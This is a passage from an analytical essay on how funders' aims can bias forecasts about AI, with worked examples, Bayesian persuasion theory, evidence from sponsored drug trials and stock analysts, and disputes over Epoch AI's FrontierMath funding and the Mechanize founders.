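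The foundation gave no reason in either notice, so the closing can't be taken as a judgment that forecasting failed. Abramovitch welcomed the change but predicted that the foundation would still spend at least $5 million a year on forecasting in 2026 and 2027. The foundation's October 2026 grant to Epoch AI is larger than the $15.9 million that the Forecasting Fund reportedly gave out in 2025, although much of Epoch's work is measurement rather than forecasting.

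One commenter in the thread thought the new arrangement would make forecasting grants more useful, because staff would presumably judge them by the same standards as the other grants in each fund. A forecast of AI-enabled cyberattacks would then compete with a project to prevent them. This disadvantages work that belongs to no single cause. QURI, a small group that makes estimation tools, went into maintenance mode. According to *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, two large funders had taken an interest in its kind of work, but both closed their programmes fairly quickly. Most of the remaining donors in the movement prefer areas such as technical AI safety.

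Newer funding follows the same pattern. EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund and listed forecasting as support for the fund's main work on safety and governance. The new fund started with about $1 million and expects most grants to be below $150,000. A grant of that size could pay for a new tool or a short study, but not for a panel like LEAP.

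### AI forecasters catch up with professionals

AI systems became about as good as people at forecasting while donors argued about paying people to do it. In the summer 2026 round of Metaculus' contest, ten professionals beat the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least that size about 94% of the time.

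| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals (0 = equal) |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Individual professionals kept a small edge, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. A buyer's choice of bots also matters a lot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so Wilson's near-tie applies only to the best systems.

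Bots also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone. In the summer of 2025, one of Metaculus' own bots came 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In late August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one of these systems, but a year earlier he wrote that AI systems couldn't compete with the best people. When the contest ended in September, AI systems finished first and second.

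The results from ForecastBench are more contested. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched the superforecasters. The superforecasters had last answered in 2024, and the institute used statistics to estimate how they would have done since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that those superforecasters had worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas the company's own teams discuss and revise theirs. The company also suspected that the systems were copying market prices. An earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

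In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked for the copying problem using ForecastBench's questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Of the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they were given. None reliably did better, after allowing for the number of tests. The leading AI system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Good Judgment's suspicion may therefore be correct, but the superforecasters didn't reliably improve on the price on these questions either. Anyone whose question already has a busy market can read the price for free, and has little reason to pay much for either kind of forecaster.

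AI forecasters are more useful where no market exists, which includes most of the questions that officials care about. ForecastBench also has questions built from statistical series, which have no market price to copy. In its preliminary results for July, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters on these questions. The Metaculus comparison was against live professionals, so the complaint about old human answers does not apply. Together, the tests are strong evidence that the best systems match professionals on short-term questions with clear answers.

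### What is left to pay for when answers are cheap

Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Rosenberg expects AI to make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. As a rough guide to what a sponsor pays, Metaculus offered bot makers $50,000 in prizes in a spring 2026 tournament and scored 297 questions, or about $168 per question. The makers also paid to run their systems.

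If the $500,000 study in the opening example cost $5,000, it would break even with a one-in-4,000 chance of changing the foundation's plans. Thousands of questions that never justified a panel's time would become worth asking. A town council could get a forecast for its own bus drivers. An official could add confidential documents to the question, which Rosenberg says matters a lot to decision-makers. He also expects AI forecasts to be easier to check, since a system can quickly answer enough questions to build a track record.

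The saving is smaller if forecasting wasn't the main expense. Suppose $100,000 of the study's price went on the forecasts and $400,000 on choosing the questions, meeting the foundation's staff and explaining the results. Cutting the price of the forecasts to a hundredth would then lower the total only from $500,000 to $401,000, and the break-even chance only from 2.5% to 2.0%. The founder of Cultivate Labs would presumably say that forecasting usually isn't the main expense.

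Cheap AI forecasts weaken the case for several things donors used to fund. Another general forecasting platform, or prizes for amateurs who answer short-term questions, would mostly produce probabilities that a good AI system can supply. Even a grant for a specialised AI forecaster needs a strong argument, because Alexander estimates that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. People are still needed when the purpose is to learn what people think. AI forecasts cannot replace LEAP, for example, because it documents the beliefs of the economists and computer scientists whom governments consult.

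Other work becomes more valuable, such as testing how far the AI systems' accuracy extends beyond ordinary questions, which nobody yet knows. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first on his list of things to find out. Policymakers most often want forecasts of this kind, but they are hard to grade because a policy is either adopted or not, so only one of the two outcomes can be observed. Researchers could test AI systems on past randomised trials that the systems have not seen, in which some people received the intervention and others did not. Forecasts for 2040 are also hard to assess, since a perfect score on questions about next month is limited evidence of accuracy about events 14 years away.

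Forecasting also involves turning vague worries into questions with checkable answers, collecting the data that will settle them, and explaining the reasoning to people who distrust a number alone. Coefficient Giving listed such tasks in its last call for forecasting proposals, and noted that a record of accuracy often fails to convince decision-makers. It expected AI to help with all these tasks, so they may get cheaper too.

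Funders so far seem to have spent hardly any money on finding out whether forecasts change decisions. The economist's planned trial would be a start. A donor could also ask an agency to write down its plans before it sees a forecast, then publish those plans and its eventual decision a year later. If AI supplied the forecasts, a donor could afford to repeat this with a hundred agencies chosen at random from a larger group.

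## How a funder's aims can bend a forecast

If a forecast can change a decision, anyone who cares about the decision has a reason to influence the forecast. An AI company may want officials to expect few accidents, and a foundation that fears AI may want them to expect many. Funding is agenda-laden if the funder gains, financially or politically, from a particular forecast. The agenda is hidden if nobody tells the forecast's users about it.

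A funder's agenda can distort a forecast even if every forecaster answers sincerely. Sempere, who considered the plan for 100 heavily funded questions on Polymarket, warns in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* that people may be tempted to use forecasting as propaganda. They could ask leading questions, choose forecasters who share their outlook, and collect probabilities from people who lose nothing by being wrong.

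### From the choice of question to the headline

A funder can bend a forecast first by choosing the questions. A foundation that worries about catastrophes might pay for 20 questions about accidents and cyberattacks and none about medicine. Even if all 20 answers were accurate, an official who read them would learn only about dangers. LEAP's ninth round dealt with catastrophes and its tenth with benefits such as longer lives, so someone who saw only the ninth would get a very different impression of the panel's views on AI from someone who saw only the tenth.

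A funder can also bend a forecast through the wording of its questions. Suppose a panel sees a 90% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will cause at least $10 million of damage by 2030, and a 10% chance that one will cause at least $10 billion. A funder who wants to alarm people can ask about the smaller sum and call it a serious attack, while one who wants to calm them can ask about the larger sum. The period a question covers matters as much as the threshold. A disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 40% chance of happening over 25 years, so two reports could express the same belief as "2%" and "40%".

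The choice of forecasters can have a larger effect than either. Suppose some researchers put the chance of a certain disaster at 2% and others put it at 30%. If a quarter of the panel say 30%, the average is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 30% = 9%. If three quarters do, the average is 23%, even though nobody has changed their mind or misreported their view. The organiser may tilt the panel unintentionally, because people who draw up a list of experts tend to start with those they know and respect.

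Real groups of forecasters do differ this much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, which had 169 participants. Specialists had given an average chance of 24.6% to the results that AI systems went on to achieve on four tests of mathematics, knowledge and reading, while superforecasters had given 9.7%. Specialists also gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and superforecasters gave 1%.

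Reweighting the answers, as LEAP's organisers did, doesn't solve this problem. It adjusts them to reflect the mix of people invited, and that mix may itself be lopsided.

The forecast also depends on how the organiser combines the answers. In the invented panel where a quarter say 30%, the mean is 9% and the median is 2%. In the panel where three quarters say 30%, the mean is 23% and the median is 30%. An organiser who wanted a high number could therefore use the mean for the first panel and the median for the second, and defend both choices because both formulas are standard. Choosing the formula does little harm if the organiser does it before seeing any answers.

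A funder's last chance to bend a forecast comes at publication, when it can choose which results to release. Suppose it pays for five panels on the same question. Because the panels have different members, their results vary by chance around an average of 10%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 4 points. If the results follow a bell curve, the highest of the five will, on average, be 1.16 standard deviations above 10%. A funder who publishes only the highest result will therefore report about 14.7%, and one who publishes only the lowest will report about 5.3%. With ten panels, the highest would be about 16.2%.

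An auditor of the published panel would find a well-run survey with honest answers. Readers could subtract 4.7 points to correct for the selection, but only if they knew that the panel's result was the highest of five. Something similar can happen even if all five panels publish, because the funder can still choose which report to send to ministers and journalists.

### Hope of renewal and the choice of staff

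Funders also influence forecasts more slowly, through the people and organisations that depend on them. Suppose an organisation expects an 80% chance of renewing a $2 million grant and thinks an unwelcome report would lower that to 75%. Publishing the report would then cost it $100,000 in expected income. Staff may never do this calculation, but they may still find a less awkward subject more interesting, or ask for another round of checks before publishing an unwelcome result.

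Fear can lead staff to censor themselves even if the funder doesn't intend to punish anyone. This self-censorship is also very hard to measure, because investigators can't find studies that nobody proposed, though they can sometimes find ones that somebody suppressed.

Small differences in renewal rates can compound. Suppose half the organisations in a field put the chance of a disaster at 2% and half put it at 30%, and the main funder believes the higher figure. Each year it renews funding for 90% of the organisations that agree with it and 70% of those that don't, and the rest close. After five years, 78% of the surviving organisations say 30%. The average forecast has risen from 16% to 24%, although no organisation has changed its forecast. A researcher who then invited a random sample of the field would get a panel skewed towards the higher figure without having favoured anyone.

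The same pattern would appear if the organisations that said 30% were better at their work and the funder had noticed. Nobody can tell which explanation is right by looking at the list of surviving organisations, and a forecast about 2060 can't be checked against the outcome for decades. The same problem arises when an organisation hires, because a manager who honestly looks for good judgment may see more of it in applicants who agree with her.

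### A judge who knows everything

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that readers can't always correct for a funder's influence, even if they know who paid, what the researchers did and everything they found. In the paper's main example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, while a judge wants the right verdict. Both start out thinking there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty.

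The prosecutor designs the investigation by choosing which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but he must by law report the full outcome. The judge knows what he wants and how he designed the investigation, and she draws the correct conclusion from the outcome. Without an investigation she would always acquit, because innocence is more likely than guilt. A perfect investigation would lead her to convict 30% of the time.

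The prosecutor can do better with an imperfect one. His best investigation always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three sevenths of innocent defendants. For 100 defendants, the results are:

| The investigation points to | Guilty defendants | Innocent defendants | Judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt | 30 | 30 | Convicts all 60 |
| Innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquits all 40 |

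When the investigation points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is 30 in 60, or 50%. The judge is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and in the model she convicts. (If she needed slightly more than 50%, the prosecutor could make the investigation slightly more accurate.) She therefore convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty.

The prosecutor gains because the judge's decision depends on a threshold. He loses nothing from strong evidence of innocence, since she would have acquitted those defendants anyway, so he makes that evidence perfect and the evidence of guilt just strong enough for her to convict. She gets 70 verdicts in 100 right, the same as if she had acquitted everyone, so only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence.

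An AI regulator could be in the judge's position. Suppose she will require licences for a new type of AI system if she thinks there is at least a 20% chance that it is dangerous, and her initial estimate is 10%. A funder who wants licences can raise her estimate to 20% half the time by paying for a test that a dangerous system always fails and a safe one fails 44% of the time. An AI company that opposes licences does best to pay for no studies, because it already has the outcome it wants and a study could only put that at risk. In this model, only the side that needs to change the regulator's mind pays for research.

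Kamenica and Gentzkow's result depends on the prosecutor being unable to fake his findings. They proved that the outcome is the same even if he can hide them, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ordered and can verify whatever he reports. Intuitively, she treats his silence as bad news for his case. Rules that require a sponsor to name itself and publish everything will prevent the trick with the five panels, but they leave the sponsor free to choose a study that suits it.

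The effect is weaker when the audience doesn't face a yes-or-no decision. In another of their examples, a lobbyist can commission a study for a politician who may set a policy anywhere along a scale. The lobbyist's ideal policy is a weighted average of what is best for society and some extreme position. He should pay for a study that reveals everything if he puts more than half the weight on what is best for society, and for no study at all if he puts less than half on it. A slanted study never serves him better, however extreme the position is.

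Kamenica and Gentzkow noted that this seems inconsistent with the many industry-funded studies that appear to favour the industry. They suggested that the audience for these studies may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may be able to distort results afterwards, or that real incentives may differ from those in the example. In AI, deciding whether to ban or license something looks more like the courtroom example, while deciding how much to spend on safety research looks more like the lobbyist example.

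The prosecutor and the judge also start from the same belief, but funders and officials often don't. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, by Alonso and Câmara, analyses persuasion between people who begin with different beliefs. If the prosecutor sincerely thought that 60% of defendants were guilty, he would expect a perfect investigation to lead to the conviction of 60% of them, and would have much less reason to order a slanted one. A foundation that is sure AI is dangerous may be glad to pay for a revealing study because it expects the results to prove it right. Sincere funders are therefore less worrying than cynical ones when a study is being designed, though they may still be slow to publish results that surprise them.

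### Forecasters who want to look well informed

A forecaster may distort her predictions even if she doesn't care how people use them. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, modelled forecasters who want only to look well informed. Each forecaster starts with the same general view of the future as her readers and also has some private evidence. The readers later see what happened and infer how good her evidence was.

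Suppose people generally expect AI to assist 30% of work hours in 2030, and one forecaster has private evidence that points to 50%. She trusts her evidence as much as the general view, so her honest forecast is 40%. Readers who expect honesty will work out from this forecast that her evidence pointed to 50%. If the outcome is around 40%, as she expects, her evidence will look poor. She would rather have readers think it pointed to 40%, so she reports 35%, the honest forecast of someone with that evidence.

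Readers who understand her incentives will not take the 35% at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that once readers allow for this behaviour, no stable arrangement exists in which her forecast reveals all she knows. In one stable arrangement, her forecast is unbiased but tells readers only whether her evidence was above or below the general view, so most of her information is lost. If the general view and her evidence each have a standard deviation of 10 points, readers who hear "above" should expect 35.6%, whether her evidence pointed to 31% or 70%.

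The same evidence can lead her to forecast 35%, 40% or 42.4%, depending on how she expects people to judge her. In a contest with very many entrants where the closest forecast wins everything, she reports 42.4% in the same model, because fewer rivals will share the prize if the outcome is far from the general view. If readers commit in advance to judging her by the size of her error, she does best by reporting her honest estimate of 40%.

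Research on real forecasters supports parts of this theory. *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (Kubik, Solomon and Hong, 1998) found that older stock analysts tend to publish before younger ones and to depart further from the consensus. This fits the idea that people who have yet to make a reputation stay close to the crowd. But Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that forecasters who already know they are good are tempted to make bold forecasts, since these are a sign of strong evidence. In the laboratory study *Looking into Crystal Balls*, by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also behaved in ways it doesn't predict.

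Ottaviani and Sørensen left out partisan forecasters, who care what readers do with the forecast. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011), a later handbook chapter, combines reputation, contests and bias in one model. The assumption that readers know the outcome before they judge the forecaster also matters, and it matters more for AI. A foundation deciding this year whether to renew a grant can't wait for the outcome of a forecast about 2060, so it has to judge the forecast by what it already believes.

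Even a fair-minded funder will then favour forecasters who agree with it. Suppose a funder thinks an event has an 80% chance of happening and is considering a forecaster. At first, it thinks she is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or mediocre (right half the time). The table shows how likely the funder should think she is to be good, if it reasons correctly from its beliefs.

| What the funder knows | Chance that she is good |
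|---|---|
| She predicts that the event will happen | 60% |
| She predicts that it will not happen | 34% |
| The outcome is known and she was right | 64% |
| The outcome is known and she was wrong | 17% |

Agreeing with the funder almost doubles the forecaster's apparent chance of being good until the outcome is known, after which agreement makes no difference. She can see this, so if she needs the grant, she has a reason to move towards the funder's view. Even a funder that sincerely wants independent advice may therefore get less of it than it thinks.

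### Sponsored trials of drugs and devices

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on how sponsors affect results. Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for many of the trials that test them, and most trial reports declare who paid. Researchers can therefore divide the trials of a group of drugs by source of funding and compare the results. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, has pooled many of these comparisons in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. The latest version, from 2017, covers 75 papers. Together, those papers compare more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

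Trials with industry sponsors were 1.27 times as likely as others to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 other trials found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether sponsorship affects those findings.

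Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. The reviewers concluded that sponsorship introduces a bias that these checks miss. The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists question framing and study design among the ways a sponsor can influence a result. For example, a company could compare its drug with a weak rival in a trial that passes every check.

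Part of the gap also has a more innocent explanation. A company will usually pay for a large trial only if it has reason to think the product works, so its trials should succeed more often than average. Because sponsors weren't assigned to trials at random, the ratio of 1.27 doesn't separate the effect of choosing promising products from the effect of choosing favorable comparisons.

In sponsored trials, the written conclusions were less likely to agree with the trial's own results (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.98). Sponsors' choice of promising products can't easily explain this mismatch.

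Newer figures show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 trials with at least some industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 with mixed funding (80%). Both shares are probably higher than among ordinary trials, because doctors are more likely to cite trials of treatments that work.

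Sponsors don't always push results upwards. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger effects in the studies without industry money. This makes some sense, because a company that trusts an exaggerated result from animals may waste a fortune on human trials. Yet 18 of 19 sponsored studies had conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others, though the difference could just about be due to chance. The effect of sponsorship seems to depend on what the sponsor plans to do with the results, and a report's conclusions may favour the sponsor more than its data do.

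### Analysts whose employers serve the companies they rate

Stock analysts are closer to AI forecasters, because they publish opinions about the future. Many work for banks that also earn fees by helping companies sell shares. An analyst is "affiliated" with a company if her bank has recently done this work for it. If she gives that company a low rating, she may annoy her bank's client.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009), in *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, studied ratings and earnings forecasts for about 2,500 US shares from 1994 to 2002. Among companies that had recently sold shares, affiliated analysts, whose banks had those companies as clients, gave an average rating of 4.02 out of 5, while other analysts gave 3.87. Affiliated analysts also waited 68 days longer before lowering a rating. Their optimism could have been sincere, since a bank may choose clients that its analysts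 already like.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar tested whether the affiliated analysts' high ratings were sincere by comparing them with the same analysts' earnings forecasts. Sincere enthusiasm should raise both. But the affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were about 7 cents a share lower than other analysts' forecasts, and those with the most favourable ratings tended to make the lowest forecasts. Company managers like high ratings, but shortly before they announce earnings they prefer a low forecast that they can beat, so the affiliated analysts' ratings and forecasts both suited them. Large investors mostly discounted the inflated ratings, while small investors took them literally.

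Analysts' career records show how employers can encourage this without ordering it. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, followed roughly 12,000 analysts at about 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious firm. Optimism also helped, since among equally accurate analysts, those who often forecast above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had sold, their career moves depended less on accuracy and more on optimism.

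Analysts may also shade forecasts for people who don't employ them. Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and so might later work for one of the companies they rate. The analysts' first forecast of the year was more optimistic for a possible future employer and their last was more pessimistic, which again gave the bank a low figure to beat. They didn't do this for banks unlikely to hire them. The more biased analysts were also more likely to move to a bank with a better reputation. Ke and Yu (2006) found signs that analysts bias forecasts to stay on good terms with managers, who can give them private information. This held even at firms with no investment banking business to protect.

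A legal settlement in 2003 provides a rough test of how much employers influence analysts' ratings. US regulators punished 12 large banks and made them separate research from investment banking, while the industry's own bodies tightened the rules for everyone. In *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, Larocque (2017) describes how she and two colleagues compared ratings from 1998 to 2009. The extra optimism of affiliated analysts fell by as much as 81% at the 12 punished banks but remained strong at the others. If the optimism had simply been sincere, punishing the employers should have had little effect on it. The bias that remained at the punished banks came only from analysts hired before the settlement. But the settlement didn't remove other pressures. Horton and colleagues found that analysts' shading towards possible future employers became more pronounced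 afterwards.

### Which lessons apply to AI forecasts

The figures from medicine and finance don't transfer to AI. Nobody seems to have sorted many AI forecasts by funder and compared them, so there is no AI equivalent of the 1.27. The direction of any bias is also harder to predict. A drug company nearly always wants its drug to look good, but an AI company might gain from forecasts of rapid progress when it is raising money and from forecasts of low risk when a parliament is debating rules. A foundation might want officials to worry more. If funders with opposing aims each paid for a share of the forecasts, some of the distortion would cancel out, but readers can't rely on this where most grants come from one foundation.

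AI forecasts can be influenced in some of the same ways as clinical trials and stock analysts' reports. A trial can pass every standard check and still favour its sponsor through its design, and a well-run AI survey can favour its funder through its questions and its choice of whom to invite. AI forecasters also depend on access, as stock analysts do. A researcher who wants to test an AI company's unreleased models or speak to its staff has a reason not to annoy the company even if she takes none of its money, and a declaration of funding would not reveal that conflict of interest.

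The public can check an analyst's earnings forecast within months, but a "buy" recommendation is vague enough to defend for years. An AI organisation might similarly publish careful numbers about next year's benchmark scores alongside much looser advice about what governments should do. If the advice is far more alarming or reassuring than the numbers imply, a reader has reason to be suspicious. However, the analysts' earnings forecasts were biased too, so a forecast isn't necessarily honest just because people can check it.

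Tests can reveal persistent distortion, but only slowly. A forecaster who keeps reporting 14.7% when the right figure is 10% will eventually see fewer of the events happen than she predicted. On average, though, her Brier penalty rises by only about 0.002 per question, and it would take about 220 unrelated questions to have an even chance of detecting the gap by the usual statistical standard. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the tournament on existential risk three years afterward, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved.

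Distant forecasts have no such check, and accuracy on near ones is a poor substitute. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. With so few questions, the accuracy scores are rough, and a correlation may appear when more questions resolve in 2030. On present evidence, though, a funder could recruit only people with excellent short-run records and still get a high or low estimate of risk by 2100, depending on which of them it invited.

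## Disputes over who pays for knowledge about AI

Since late 2024, people have publicly disputed four cases in which money may have affected what outsiders learn about AI. Two involve Epoch AI, whose data many forecasters use, one involves OpenAI's economists, and the broadest involves donors whose wealth comes partly from AI companies. There is proof in only one case, over a mathematics benchmark, that an organisation withheld a sponsor's name from people with good reason to want it, and there is no proof in any of them that a funder changed a forecast.

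### FrontierMath and its unnamed sponsor

OpenAI paid Epoch AI to produce the 300 advanced problems at the core of the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch had first approached several possible funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. Epoch's list of funders doesn't give the price, but Epoch's job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. At those rates, 300 problems would have cost $90,000 to $300,000 before salaries and overheads.

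Epoch announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. Its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and reported a score of about 25% on the benchmark. Epoch then thanked OpenAI for its "support" in a revised version of its paper. Readers still didn't know that OpenAI owned all 300 problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch confirmed this in January 2025, after critics raised the question.

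More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the benchmark. Epoch told some of them that an AI company was paying, without saying which one, and told others nothing about the funding. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but it doesn't excuse telling some contributors nothing, because Epoch says it was always free to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

Some of the mathematicians might have refused the work if they had known who would receive it. Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and keep the problems out of email, so they could reasonably have assumed that no AI company would see the answers. Not knowing who would receive their work harmed them, whatever OpenAI did with the problems.

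The harm to the benchmark is only suspected. OpenAI could have trained a model on the solutions, or it could have run the test on dozens of experimental models and kept whichever changes raised the score. Rival companies couldn't do either, because Epoch can't share the questions and answers with them without OpenAI's written consent.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake and should have insisted on being open with the mathematicians. He added that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the problems. Critics asked for the promise in writing, though one contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders would have trouble checking whether OpenAI had kept it. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's 25% score was genuine but said that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before running its own test.

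For that test, Epoch set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. The test could expose gross cheating but would probably miss a modest advantage. Suppose a model scores 25% on the other 250 problems. If the 50 are equally hard, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/50 + 1/250)), or about 6.7 points. By the usual statistical standard, the model would have to score about 13 points lower on the 50 problems before anyone could rule out chance. OpenAI also receives the wording of the 50 problems, so in principle it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

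One participant in the debate doubted that OpenAI's access mattered much, and pointed out that the company already had plenty of hard problems to train on and that an exaggerated score wouldn't make AI advance any faster. But an exaggerated score would matter to LEAP's panelists, who have predicted FrontierMath results. A panelist who judged the models' mathematical ability correctly could still lose points if a score also reflected the sponsor's access to the test.

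Epoch promised to tell all future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. It also began contacting existing contributors individually. Its public funding list now includes OpenAI's commission and later work for Google DeepMind. But OpenAI kept ownership of the 300 problems and commissioned a further, harder set.

### Mechanize and the donors who paid for Epoch AI

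Foundations that worry about AI's dangers paid for much of Epoch's early work. By one critic's count, Coefficient Giving had given it about $9 million by April 2025. That month, Besiroglu, who had helped to found Epoch, and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced a company called Mechanize. It planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for teaching AI systems to do people's jobs, and its eventual aim was to automate the whole economy. Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that, on its website, Mechanize put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year and called the potential market "absurdly large".

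The founders were open about all of this. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Besiroglu and Erdil said they would stay for about another month. During that month, the two had a clear conflict of interest, though a public one, because they worked for a research organisation while preparing to run a company that could profit from its knowledge.

It is less clear what donors knew about the views of Epoch's staff. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, wrote that he had started it partly to gather evidence about AI's risks and had become more sceptical of them as he learned more. He said he had tried to be open about this, but had changed his mind often and couldn't announce every change. In early 2023 Epoch was raising money to last until September 2025, so it may have spent some donations after its leaders' views had moved away from the donors'. One commentator asked whether an organisation in that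 position should offer to return unspent money, but acknowledged that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. Other critics argued more generally that forecasters learn a lot from people who trust them enough to speak freely, and that those people may say less if they think a researcher will use the information to start a company. One critic compared the founders to a lawyer who learns her trade at an environmental charity and then takes a lucrative job with a timber company. Governments often restrict what officials may do just after leaving office, partly to avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest.

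Barnett replied that he had never used money meant for slowing AI to speed it up. Mechanize was a new company with separate funding. As far as he knew, there was nothing in the grant that had paid his salary about slowing AI, and he thought it absurd that a donor's opinions should bind a former employee for life. He said Mechanize didn't plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic objected that the word "meaningful" was vague enough to allow a lot of use. Barnett answered that nobody had offered evidence against him and that he had already denied the charge.

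Barnett is more convincing on the narrow question of whether money was misused. His critics suspected that Mechanize would benefit from Epoch's work, but they didn't identify a dataset or test that it had taken. His reply doesn't resolve the wider complaint that the founders had spent years studying AI's progress with donors' money and would almost inevitably take what they had learned with them. The same is true of nearly everyone who changes jobs, including people who leave AI companies to work on safety. A rule that employees may never use their experience against a former funder's wishes would stop those people too.

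Some critics concluded that organisations should be more careful about whom they hire. But an organisation might then choose forecasters for their opinions. If it hired only people who expected human-level AI soon and thought it very dangerous, its forecasts would repeat the beliefs it had hired them for. One of Mechanize's founders, who had worked at Epoch, thought such AI was 30 to 40 years away. If a donor had screened him out for that view, Epoch's staff would have been more politically reliable, but its forecasts would have been less informative.

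The organisation could instead hire people with a range of views but ask all of them to accept limits on what they do next. This is more promising, because someone can expect slow progress and still want to avoid speeding AI up. But people who think AI is mostly beneficial would be the least willing to accept such limits, so the organisation would still lose many of the forecasters who disagreed with its donors.

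A critic of the founders worried that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic. Stock analysts face a similar temptation when they write about companies that might one day employ them. A forecaster who hopes to raise money for an AI company has a reason to overlook evidence that AI will be disappointing or dangerous. A forecaster who hopes for a career funded by safety donors has the opposite incentive, so the pressure on a whole organisation could be in either direction.

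Sevilla's comments show how little a forecast may reveal about the forecaster's aims. He wrote that he would not personally accept a 100-year delay even if it cut the chance that AI would be bad for the world from 15% to 1%. With a delay that long, everyone he knew would probably die before AI could help them. Someone very worried about AI could share his 15% estimate and gladly accept the delay. Better forecasting would not settle that disagreement, because it is about what matters. Sevilla also noted that *AI 2027* relied heavily on Epoch's data, although he disagreed with the scenario.

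The three founders left and Sevilla stayed. Epoch's main donor, Coefficient Giving, doesn't seem to have felt betrayed enough to stop funding it. In October 2026, some 18 months after the launch, it made its largest grant to Epoch, which accounts for nearly half of everything it has given the organisation.

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI pays a team of economists to study how AI affects work and the economy. The company has an interest in what they find, because forecasts of mass unemployment could bring regulation and bad publicity. Readers can take this into account when they see the company's name on a study, but not when the company decides not to publish one.

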